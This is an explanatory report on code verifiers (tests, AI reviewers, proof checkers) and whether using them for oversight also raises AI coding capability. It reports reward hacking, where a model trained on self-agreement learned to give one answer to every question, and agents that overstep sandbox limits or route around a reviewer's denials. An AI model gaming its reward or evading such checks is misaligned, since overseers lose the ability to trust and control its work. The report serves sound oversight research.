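# Whether better code verifiers can be kept for oversight without boosting AI capability

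## What a code verifier is and why its two uses are hard to separate

A code verifier is anything that judges whether code is correct or safe. It may be a set of tests, an AI model that reads the code, or a program that checks a mathematical proof about it. Software teams have long used verifiers to catch mistakes, and AI developers now also use them to make AI models better at writing code. People who work on AI safety want better verifiers for oversight, which is humans' ability to know and control what AI systems produce. Some of them would rather not speed up AI capability as well.

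Oversight is in demand because AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, write code faster than people can read it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It found that successive AI tools had together raised coding activity by 180% but software releases by only 30%, and it attributes the difference to human bottlenecks. One bottleneck is review. A programmer normally submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before it joins the main code. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a Harvard working paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. The working paper found that after a firm adopts coding agents, pull requests go up by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval goes up by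 56.1%.

People at those firms still read the code, but other studies suggest that human review is less common elsewhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agent-written pull requests receive no review comments, against 37.9% of human-written ones, though someone may have read them without commenting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, among agent-written pull requests that are reviewed, 57.6% are reviewed only by AI agents and 8.1% only by humans. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but together these studies show that programs already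 do a good deal of the checking.

### Tests, AI reviewers and proof checkers

Suppose someone asks a generator (the AI model or agent that writes code) for a function that sorts a list of numbers. The generator writes one that sorts correctly but silently drops duplicates.

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a test of a sorting function might give it 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. The faulty function would pass that test but fail on 2, 1, 2, a case the test's author may not have thought of. Real test suites have similar gaps. *CodeMidas* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, cites earlier research that found wrong patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of software repairs.

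An AI reviewer is a language model that reads the code, sometimes runs it, and gives an opinion. It might point out that the function keeps only one copy of each number. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) presents a more elaborate reviewer, ARBITER, which returns a verdict, a diagnosis and an input on which the code fails. The failing input is more useful than the other two because anyone can run it to confirm the failure, whereas a person has to trust the diagnosis or work through it.

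A proof checker, or formal verifier, needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must guarantee. A specification for sorting requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain every number exactly as often as the input does. A person or model then supplies a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible list, and the checker checks each step. No valid proof exists for the function that drops duplicates, so it fails even if nobody thought to test duplicates. The weak point is the specification. If it required only ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list counts as sorted.

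### Two kinds of error

Tests and AI reviewers make two kinds of mistakes. A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes code that is wrong or harmful, and a false alarm when it flags code that is fine. If a generator writes 100 programs, 40 of them correct, and a verifier accepts 36 of the correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones, it has made 12 false acceptances and 4 false alarms.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
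|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong programs | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The verifier falsely accepts 12 of the 60 wrong programs (20%) and raises false alarms on 4 of the 40 correct ones (10%). Keeping only the accepted programs leaves 48, of which 36 work. That share, 75%, is the acceptance precision.

Work on AI code review also reports "precision", but usually means the share of the reviewer's complaints that are right. In the table, the verifier complains about 52 programs and 48 of them are wrong, which gives 92%. The same verifier therefore has a precision of 92% or 75% on the same programs, depending on which column one counts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) count complaints in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* when they discuss OpenAI's code reviewer, which they tuned to miss a few more problems to get fewer spurious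 comments.

Taken to an extreme, that tuning can make the two numbers very different. For example, a reviewer might flag only the 20 most blatantly broken programs out of 100. Every complaint is right, so its precision as a reviewer is 100%. But 40 of the 80 programs it accepts are wrong, so its acceptance precision is only 50%. A developer might enjoy working with this reviewer, but it would be a poor filter.

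Acceptance precision also depends on the generator. Suppose the verifier still accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones. If a stronger generator gets 80 programs in 100 right, the verifier accepts 72 correct programs and 4 wrong ones, for a precision of 95%. If a weak generator gets only 10 right, it accepts 9 correct programs and 18 wrong ones, and precision falls to 33%. Adding more verifiers doesn't necessarily help, because their mistakes overlap. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight AI judges.

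### Five uses of a verdict

A verdict does nothing by itself. A person or a system has to act on it, and there are five ways to do so:

- report it to a human, who decides what to do;
- block the code, so that it does not run or join the main code;
- choose among several attempts, keeping one that the verifier accepts;
- tell the generator what to fix and let it try again;
- train the generator, so that it writes acceptable code more often in future.

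Reporting and blocking serve oversight, but the same verifier can be used unmodified for choosing, fixing and training, which make the coding system better at its job. The literature that *CodeMidas* reviews has examples of all three that rely on little more than running code. One system uses machine-written tests to help choose among programs, another gives the generator the results of running its code so that it can revise, and CodeMidas trains agents on whether their code passes.

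The effect of choosing is the simplest to calculate. If the generator in the example keeps writing programs until the verifier accepts one, the accepted program is correct 75% of the time, compared with 40% for the generator alone. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls this 35-point difference the "verifier gain". If the generator is limited to five independent attempts, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is about 96%, and three quarters of what it accepts is correct, so the system succeeds about 72% of the time. Further attempts add almost nothing, because the success rate can't exceed the verifier's acceptance precision of 75%. The system has nearly doubled its success rate without any change to the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon,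 Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of this kind on reasoning and mathematics tasks. Using many imperfect verifiers together to select among an ordinary language model's answers raised its performance to the level of o3-mini, a model that OpenAI had specifically trained to reason.

Blocking is an oversight use of a verifier, but it can also improve a coding agent's output, because the agent rarely gives up when something blocks it. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a verifier that scores an agent's work in progress. A low score can either stop the run or make the agent retry before any human sees the code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies risky actions and gives its reasons. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, this reviewer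 denied seven. The coding agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. That is a good outcome, but the reviewer also gave the coding agent feedback on what to fix. And when a blocked agent retries until something passes, the verifier is in effect choosing among its attempts, which is the procedure with the 75% figure in the last paragraph.

### Training on verdicts

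A verifier has to be run each time it is used to choose or fix code, but training a generator with it improves the generator itself, and that improvement remains after the verifier is removed.

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts at a task and an algorithm reinforces the ones that receive a reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the reward is 1 if an automatic check finds the answer correct and 0 if it does not. For code, the check can be a short function. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one that runs a program against its tests, with a three-second time limit, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The generator, called the policy during training, makes a batch of attempts at one task. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training on Python problems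 with unreliable checkers, uses batches of eight. If two of the eight pass, the average reward is 0.25. In the simplified form given in *Ockhamareto* (2026), the algorithm subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so the two that passed score +0.75 and the six that failed score −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so, and moves on to the next task. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is 0 and the algorithm learns nothing from the batch.

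If the 100 programs are all attempts at a single task, the average reward is 0.48. Subtracting that average gives each accepted program a score of +0.52 and each rejected one −0.48. Correct programs earn a reward of 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so training still favors correct programs overall. But it reinforces the 12 wrong programs that the verifier accepted as strongly as the 36 correct ones it accepted. If the generator happens to produce a type of wrong program that the verifier always accepts, training will lead it to produce more of them.

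Researchers call this reward hacking, and Shafayat and colleagues observed an extreme case when they trained a mathematics model using agreement among its own answers as the reward. Accuracy at first rose to roughly double that of the starting model. With longer training on one of the datasets, the model learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which made its answers agree perfectly, and accuracy collapsed. Agreement is a much weaker check than a good test suite, so the collapse is little evidence of how quickly a strong verifier would fail. It still gives overseers a reason, separate from concerns about capability, to object to training against a verifier, because the generator may learn to make the mistakes that verifier misses.

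Developers can also use proof checkers to train models. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used rewards from the proof checker for the programming language Dafny to raise a model's average score on held-out tasks from 0.022 to 0.539. The paper warns that rising reward does not by itself show real skill, since a model can also exploit the way the reward is built up in stages.

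### The generation-verification gap

The usual reason for expecting a verifier to catch a generator's mistakes is that checking code can be easier than writing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes many tries to solve and almost no effort to check. Similarly, one well-chosen input may be enough to show that a program is broken, while writing a working one can take a long search. The alignment researcher Jan Leike listed "Evaluation is easier than generation" among his reasons for optimism in the 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. If the principle holds, people with modest AI help could supervise systems whose work they could not have produced themselves.

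This difference is called the generation-verification gap, but papers define it differently. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the average quality of a generator's output after filtering by the verifier, minus the average quality before. In the running example that is 75 − 40, or 35 points. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the same term for how often a correct answer is among the attempts but the system fails to pick it. With five attempts, at least one program is correct 92% of the time and the system delivers a correct one 72% of the time, so their gap is 20 points. A better verifier widens the gap under Song's definition and narrows it under Saad-Falcon's.

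It is less certain how far the principle holds for code than the Sudoku example suggests. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) traces the computational kind of gap to the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The problems in that question are easy to check by definition, and confirming that a program has no security hole is not obviously one of them. The programmer can stick to constructions they understand, while the checker has to deal with whatever code turns up and rule out every attack. The gap therefore has to be measured case by case. Song and colleagues, working with mathematics problems, found that it was zero or negative when the smallest models checked their own answers. Across pairs of models, it grew with the verifier's ability and shrank with the generator's.

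Oversight and self-improvement both depend on this gap. If it is zero, accepted programs are correct no more often than the generator's output in general, and a human who reads the verdict learns nothing about whether the code works. If it is positive, the verdict is informative, and anyone can use it for training. Song and colleagues show that a model trained to imitate its own filtered output improves by at least the size of the gap, minus whatever it loses through imperfect imitation. In the example, training on the 48 accepted programs could raise the generator's accuracy from 40% to about 75%.

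Suppose a safety team improves the verifier and cuts its false acceptances from 12 to 6. Overseers then miss half as many bad programs. Acceptance precision also rises to 36/42, or 86%, so the same improvement adds almost 11 points to what anyone could gain by using the verifier to select programs.

### What the proposal assumes

The textbook section *Safety and General Capabilities* advises safety researchers to watch for side effects of their work on capability and to speed up safety by more than they speed up everything else. Applied to code, the advice becomes a proposal to build better verifiers and keep them for oversight. It rests on four premises:

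1. A better verifier improves oversight.
2. Its owner can restrict it to oversight.
3. Restricted use does not leak into what coding systems can do.
4. The restriction survives commercial pressure.

The premise that better verifiers help oversight is the easiest to accept, though developers can undo the benefit by trusting a verifier too much. In the talk version of OpenAI's work, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz warned that developers might treat a clean review as proof that code is safe. If they stop reading the code a verifier accepts, they won't catch the code it wrongly accepts.

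Restricting a verifier means deciding which of the five uses to forbid. A ban on training alone still allows choosing and fixing, which already raise the success rate. A stricter rule that lets only humans see the verdict loses the speed that made automatic checking attractive when agents began to produce code faster than people could review it.

A verifier built for oversight can also improve coding models in ways that are harder to see. When a programmer fixes code after reading a verifier's report, a later model may learn from the corrected program. Records of which complaints developers acted on are also useful data, and Trębacz mentioned "extra training signals" among the benefits of putting a reviewer into daily use. The size of this capability spillover, the gain in coding ability that comes from an oversight verifier, is an empirical question.

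Woodruff cites a simulation by Chen and Stratton that indicates the scale of the commercial pressure. Software output at the simulated firms rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if code review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does.

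## Measuring how much capability a verifier adds

Capability spillover is how much better a coding system performs with a verifier built for oversight than it would have without it. Measuring spillover requires deciding what the system without the verifier looks like, which tasks to set, and who judges whether the code works.

A company without a safety team's new verifier usually still has its old tests, and it can use the same computing power for something else. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters by testing a small open model with different verifiers on hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming. Four artificial verifiers rejected 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and three more used the benchmark's own tests. Methods that chose among attempts or fed verdicts back to the model did worse as the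 verifier weakened. The paper's own method, in which the model invents practice problems related to the target and trains on them, did about equally well at every strength, and raised the success rate by 35 percentage points with no verifier.

A company that already used this kind of self-play would therefore gain little from a better verifier, while a company that relied on sampling would gain a lot. The exception was problems the model solved less than 10% of the time, where self-play barely helped but sampling with a strong verifier could still pick out the rare correct program. Spillover may be largest on the hardest tasks, and an average over easy and hard tasks could hide it.

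Which tasks to measure also depends on how people use the verifier. Using it to choose or fix a model's outputs helps only on tasks where someone runs it. Training a model with it changes the model on all tasks, so the measurement has to include some tasks the verifier was never used on.

The verifier can't also be the judge of whether the programs it accepts are correct. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted programs using the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python problems, and then scored them with much larger test suites. They point out that using the original tests for both steps would have hidden the false acceptances, because every accepted program would have counted as correct.

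Separate tests are better but still miss errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took AI-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's private tests and submitted them to LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Scoring can also be too harsh. An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in the project's own verifier, 24 of which made it reject correct work. The auditors had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

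### Gain from choosing among attempts

For choosing, verifier gain is a simple estimate. Let *p* be the generator's accuracy, *t* the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong programs that it accepts. Lu and colleagues calculate the gain as follows:

acceptance precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

verifier gain = acceptance precision − *p*

In the example with 100 programs, *p* is 0.4, *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.2, which gives a precision of 75% and a gain of 35 points.

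Suppose a safety team cuts the false acceptances from 12 to 3 and leaves the false alarms as they were. The verifier now stops 57 of the 60 wrong programs instead of 48, so the share of wrong code stopped rises from 80% to 95%. It accepts 36 correct programs and 3 wrong ones, which raises precision to about 92% and the gain to about 52 points. The same change also adds 17 points to what the generator can achieve by resampling.

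The gain is a limit because it assumes that the generator can keep trying until the verifier accepts something. Iyengar gives the formula for a limited number of attempts. If *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt, whether right or wrong, then

success after *N* attempts = acceptance precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The bracketed term is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the *N* attempts. Here *s* is 0.48 for the original verifier and 0.39 for the improved one. The table shows how often the system delivers a correct program and how often a wrong one. In the remaining cases it delivers nothing.

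| Attempts allowed | Original verifier: correct | Original verifier: wrong | Improved verifier: correct | Improved verifier: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 12% | 36% | 3% |
| 2 | 55% | 18% | 58% | 5% |
| 5 | 72% | 24% | 85% | 7% |
| 10 | 75% | 25% | 92% | 8% |
| No limit | 75% | 25% | 92% | 8% |

With a single attempt, the improvement adds nothing to capability. The system delivers a correct program 36% of the time with either verifier, which is less than the generator's own 40% because of the four false alarms. All of the spillover comes from retrying, which also reduces the safety benefit. With the original verifier, going from one attempt to five raises the chance of delivering a wrong program from 12% to 24%.

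It also makes false acceptances worse than false alarms, because a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong program, while a false alarm leads to one more attempt. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also point out that when there are many candidates, a verifier can miss some correct ones as long as those it accepts are reliable.

### How well the estimate predicts real gains

Lu and colleagues estimated verifier gain for 37 models on nine benchmarks of logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. To check the estimate, they tested 12 of the models in all 144 solver-verifier pairings, letting the solver try up to ten times until the verifier accepted an answer. The estimated gain correlated with the measured gain, and the correlation was considerably stronger at ten attempts than at three, as expected if the estimate is a limit that the gain approaches with more attempts. This is good evidence that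 the estimate can rank pairs of models by gain, but weaker evidence that it predicts the size of the gain. Because none of the benchmarks involves writing code, applying even the ranking to code is an extrapolation.

Real gains will probably fall short of the formula, partly because the table gives every attempt the same 40% chance of success, while real tasks differ in difficulty. Iyengar reports that one small model's attempts at problems from a mathematics benchmark succeeded 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems.

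Hard tasks also lower the verifier's precision. The generator solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to tasks on which the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong program. Stroebl and colleagues found that the rate of false acceptances on HumanEval rose with the number of attempts. When they weighted the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even if computing was free. A company that cares about bugs would therefore stop well before reaching the full gain.

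The verifier's error rates also change with the generator. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed, those by weaker models were more often wrong. Both results can hold because weak models write many more wrong programs, even though most of these are obviously broken and the wrong programs from strong models are harder to tell from correct ones. A gain measured with one generator may therefore not hold for next year's.

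### Independence raises the gain

Lu and colleagues also found that the gain from verification was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked another model from its own family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' answers were more similar. Training models to reason widened the difference, making them worse at checking themselves and better at checking other families. One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they go. In two such families, 73% and 96% of answers contained phrases like "let me check", compared with 1% to 2% in two older families.

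*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found a similar bias when nine AI judges graded 39 models on exam questions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Qwen model scored 41%.

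Overseers have reason to want an independent verifier, since a model that shares the generator's blind spots will miss the same bugs. But an independent verifier also adds more capability. The same seems to hold for training, where Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two differed more. A safety team could reduce this gain by choosing a verifier similar to the generator, but that verifier would let more wrong code through.

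The evidence for code is less clear. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, ten of them Python modules, and compared ten ways of reviewing them. When the model that wrote the code reviewed it in a fresh session, it scored 40.7 on a measure that combines how many errors a reviewer finds with how many of its complaints are correct. The best reviewer from another company scored 37.2. Across all 30 pieces, one review by the original model and one by an outside model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the outside model may just have been the better reviewer. With ten modules and no error bars on the code scores, the study doesn't overturn the cross-family finding, but it is a reason not to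 assume the finding is as strong for code.

### Gain from feedback and from training

Verifier gain measures only how much a verifier helps in choosing among programs. When a generator uses a verdict to revise its code, the result also depends on how often the revision works. Suppose the original verifier flags 48 wrong programs and 4 correct ones out of 100, and the generator gets one chance to revise each flagged program. If it repairs a quarter of the flagged wrong programs and does no harm to the correct ones, accuracy rises from 40% to 52%. The improved verifier flags 57 wrong programs, which at the same repair rate adds only about two more percentage points, compared with the 17 it added under unlimited resampling.

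Real repair rates can be lower still. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model on 1,319 mathematics questions and had it retry the answers that a verifier flagged. Replacing every flagged answer with its retry produced a net gain of only 8 correct answers. A perfect detector with the same 540 retries would have gained an estimated 66, because a retry repaired a wrong answer only 12.3% of the time. Doubling the repair rate would have helped as much as perfect detection.

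A safety team can therefore increase the spillover without changing any of the verifier's verdicts. If the verifier starts explaining each failure, and the explanations raise the repair rate in the example from a quarter to a half, 24 programs get fixed instead of 12. Verifier gain stays at 35 points because it depends only on what the verifier accepts and rejects, so an evaluation that reports only verifier gain would miss the extra repairs.

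For training, the spillover is the improvement that remains when the trained model is tested without the verifier. The verifier's precision appears to matter here too, since in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), wrong programs in the training data did far more damage than losing correct ones.

### Why correlation is not enough

An earlier way of telling safety work from capability work examined benchmarks instead of experimenting on individual techniques. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything apart from general capability. If they did not, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

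They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

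Two of the benchmarks came from research on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Their correlations with capability were 77.7% and 88.8%, while the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. According to *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a post about the paper, around half of all the safety benchmarks examined correlated highly with capability.

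This was a useful warning about benchmarks, but the method can't measure how much capability a verifier adds, because it compares different models. A larger model trained on more data tends to do better at most things, including writing and judging code, so the two abilities would correlate strongly even if improving one had no effect on the other. In the table above, a verifier that only blocks a single attempt adds nothing to capability, however capable the model inside it is.

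Ren and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Brier score, which measures how close a model's stated probabilities are to what turns out to be true. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%, so researchers can learn little from it about which model is better at judging its own uncertainty. They can still use it to compare two ways of adjusting one model's probabilities.

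A low correlation can also mislead. Lu and colleagues found that false acceptance rates did not fall consistently as models got larger, and often rose. Under the correlation method, a benchmark of false acceptances might therefore look like a pure safety measure, even though reducing false acceptances raised the gain from 35 to 52 points.

### An experiment with four arms

To find out what a verifier causes, researchers have to keep the generator the same and change only how it uses the verifier. A sound experiment would have four arms:

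1. **No verifier.** The generator works alone, with as much computing power as the other arms get. It can spend this on something like a majority vote among its own attempts.
2. **Block only.** The generator makes one attempt. The verifier can stop the code, but the generator never learns of the verdict and doesn't try again.
3. **Resample or feed back.** After a rejection, the generator tries again. In half the runs it learns only that it failed, and in the other half it also sees the diagnosis, which separates the effect of choosing from the effect of feedback.
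4. **Train.** Researchers train the generator on the verdicts, remove the verifier, and test the model on new tasks.

Researchers would run the last three arms twice, once with the existing verifier and once with the improved one, because a safety team needs to know how much capability its own improvement adds. They would score every arm with tests that no arm had used, and count both the correct and the wrong programs delivered. For a verifier meant to catch only deliberate sabotage, they would have to plant some sabotage for it to find.

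Two studies have run parts of this experiment. Iyengar tested the block-only arm with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Working alone, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues. When an AI reviewer could discard its single attempt, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second try. On that evidence, blocking alone reduces capability. Yoshiyama and colleagues tested choosing and feedback with a range of verifiers, but they scored the final results with LiveCodeBench's full set of tests, which was also their strongest verifier. Neither study tested one verifier in all four arms.

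The experiment would also have to be large. With 500 tasks, one run per task and a success rate near 40%, the difference between two arms would have a standard error of about 3 points. That is as large as the improved verifier's effect when the generator has two attempts, so a small study that found no spillover would be weak evidence that there is none. Using the same tasks in every arm and repeating the runs would reduce the noise.

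### The ratio of safety to spillover

Dividing the safety benefit by the spillover reduces the results to a single number. Ren and colleagues call work that improves safety disproportionately "differential safety progress", and a high ratio looks like a sign of it. In the example, the improved verifier stops 15 points more of the wrong code and adds 17 points of gain, a ratio of about 0.9. A second project with the same safety benefit but only 5 points of gain would have a ratio of 3, which would give a funder a reason to prefer it.

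But the ratio depends heavily on factors unrelated to the verifier. The next table shows the same improvement applied to three generators, on the generous assumption that the verifier's error rates are the same for each.

| Generator's accuracy | Extra wrong code stopped | Acceptance precision, before and after | Added gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 points | 33% to 67% | 33 points | 0.45 |
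| 40% | 15 points | 75% to 92% | 17 points | 0.9 |
| 80% | 15 points | 95% to 99% | 4 points | 3.9 |

The verifier is the same in every row, but the ratio is more than eight times as high with the best generator as with the worst. A developer who wanted a good score could get one by testing with a stronger model or by limiting the number of attempts. With only one attempt, the added capability is zero and the ratio is undefined.

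The two quantities also have different units. Stopping 15 percentage points more of the wrong code could mean fewer typing errors on a web page or fewer security holes in a bank's software, and dividing by a change in benchmark score treats them alike. The ratio hides scale too. A project that adds 30 points to both quantities has the same ratio as one that adds 0.3, though only the first would much affect the pace of AI development. A more informative report would give the safety benefit and the spillover separately for each arm, along with the generator's accuracy and the number of attempts it had.

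## Using a verifier only at deployment

The simplest way to reserve a verifier for oversight is to run it on finished or proposed code and never use its output to train the generator. This deployment-only use can still add capability, because a coding system's ability doesn't depend only on its model's weights. Coding agents often get more done with a verifier than without one, and how much more depends on what happens after the verdict.

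### Logging and blocking

The most restrained option is silent logging, in which the verifier records its verdicts for people to read later and the agent never sees them. This can't change the agent's success rate on the task at hand, but people may act on what they read. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic had a model grade coding sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Where users had approved the agent's actions by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% where an automatic checker had approved them. Anthropic cited this result when it made the automatic checker the default, and it reports that business users of the checker ship about 25% more pull requests. The checker may not explain the whole increase, since those users may differ from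 other developers in other ways. Still, Anthropic used a safety log to help justify a change that lets agents do more work.

A verifier that blocks an agent's actions without letting it retry can't raise the success rate of an agent that would otherwise work unchecked. But many agents have to wait for a person's permission, and replacing that person with an automatic verifier lets them get more done.

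OpenAI uses Auto-review as a deployment-only verifier for Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can edit certain files and run commands but can't use the network. Before Auto-review, users could either approve each step outside the sandbox themselves or remove the restrictions. Now they can leave the decision to a separate AI agent. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them, and the user had to intervene only three times. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that Auto-review reduces stops about 200-fold overall.

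Auto-review improves safety. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. But it also makes long unattended runs practical, and the size of this capability spillover depends on what the user would have done without it. Someone who would have approved every step gets a much more productive agent, while someone who would have removed all restrictions gets a safer and perhaps slightly slower one.

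### Retrying after a refusal

When Auto-review denies an action, Codex receives the reasons and an instruction not to seek the same outcome through a workaround, according to OpenAI's product documentation (*Auto-review*). Codex may continue only by a materially safer route. Otherwise, it must stop and ask. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials, which lets it finish tasks that would otherwise have stalled.

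Some of the benefit of a refusal comes from making the agent work longer. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent, using seven models. In one group of designs, the software refused to let the agent finish and told it to keep working, although no separate checker had looked at the work. This raised average success by 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 4.1 to 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. It also raised costs by roughly 50% to 75%. The study used only about 30 tasks from each benchmark, so differences of a point or two mean little. Without a comparison group that receives uninformative refusals, an experiment that credits a verifier with the whole improvement after a retry will overstate the verifier's spillover.

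### Choosing the best of many attempts

A company can also have an agent attempt a task many times and use a verifier to pick which result to deliver. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to do this for software repairs and then tested it as a training reward, so their results show what a ban on using verifiers in training would and would not prevent.

To build the verifier, they collected more than 400,000 records of coding agents at work, of which about 100,000 were usable. They labelled each run as a success or a failure by running tests that should fail on the original code and pass once an agent has repaired it. They then trained a language model to read the whole record, including the final code change, and answer YES or NO to the question of whether the agent had resolved the issue. The verifier's score comes from the probabilities it gives to the two answers:

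score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

The trained verifier never runs the code, and it needs a lot of training data to be reliable. Versions trained on fewer than 5,000 runs could do worse as the number of attempts grew, because a single bad repair with a mistakenly high score can be chosen over a good one.

On SWE-bench Verified, the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Flash resolved 51.6% of issues with one attempt and 62.0% when the verifier SWE-RM chose among 32 attempts. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max went from 67.0% to 74.6%. Most of Qwen3-Coder-Flash's improvement came from the better verifier rather than the extra computing power, since it resolved only 51.2% to 54.6% of issues when four earlier verifiers chose among 32 attempts.

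Other studies have found gains of similar size. *SWE-World* (2026) reports an increase from 55.0% to 68.2% on the same benchmark with only eight attempts. In *Beyond the Verdict*, a verifier called ARBITER chose among 64 competitive programming solutions written by a mid-sized model. This raised success on LiveCodeBench from 66.2% to 84.6%, compared with 86.3% for a perfect verifier. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) reports that stopping early on a verifier's advice gave a gain of 17.7 points with 83% fewer attempts.

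SWE-RM had a smaller effect as a training reward than as a way to select among attempts. Shum and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, once with tests as the only reward and once with SWE-RM's score added to the test result. Each trained model then made a single attempt at each issue, without a verifier. The model trained on tests alone resolved 51.8% of issues, and the one trained on both resolved 54.8%. Using SWE-RM only at deployment would have ruled out just this 3-point gain. Selection with SWE-RM added 10 points for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, but the comparison is rough because the models differed, selection used 32 times as many attempts, and the training baseline already had a useful reward.

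How well a verifier selected among repair attempts did not predict how well it worked as a training reward. Two early versions of the verifier improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When Shum and colleagues used them as rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training unstable until it collapsed. Their explanation is that selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, while training uses every attempt's score. The version that failed was more likely to score a wrong repair above a correct one. It was also poorly calibrated, meaning its scores did not match the actual chance that a repair was correct. A poorly calibrated verifier might, for example, give a score of 0.9 to repairs that are correct only 60% of the time.

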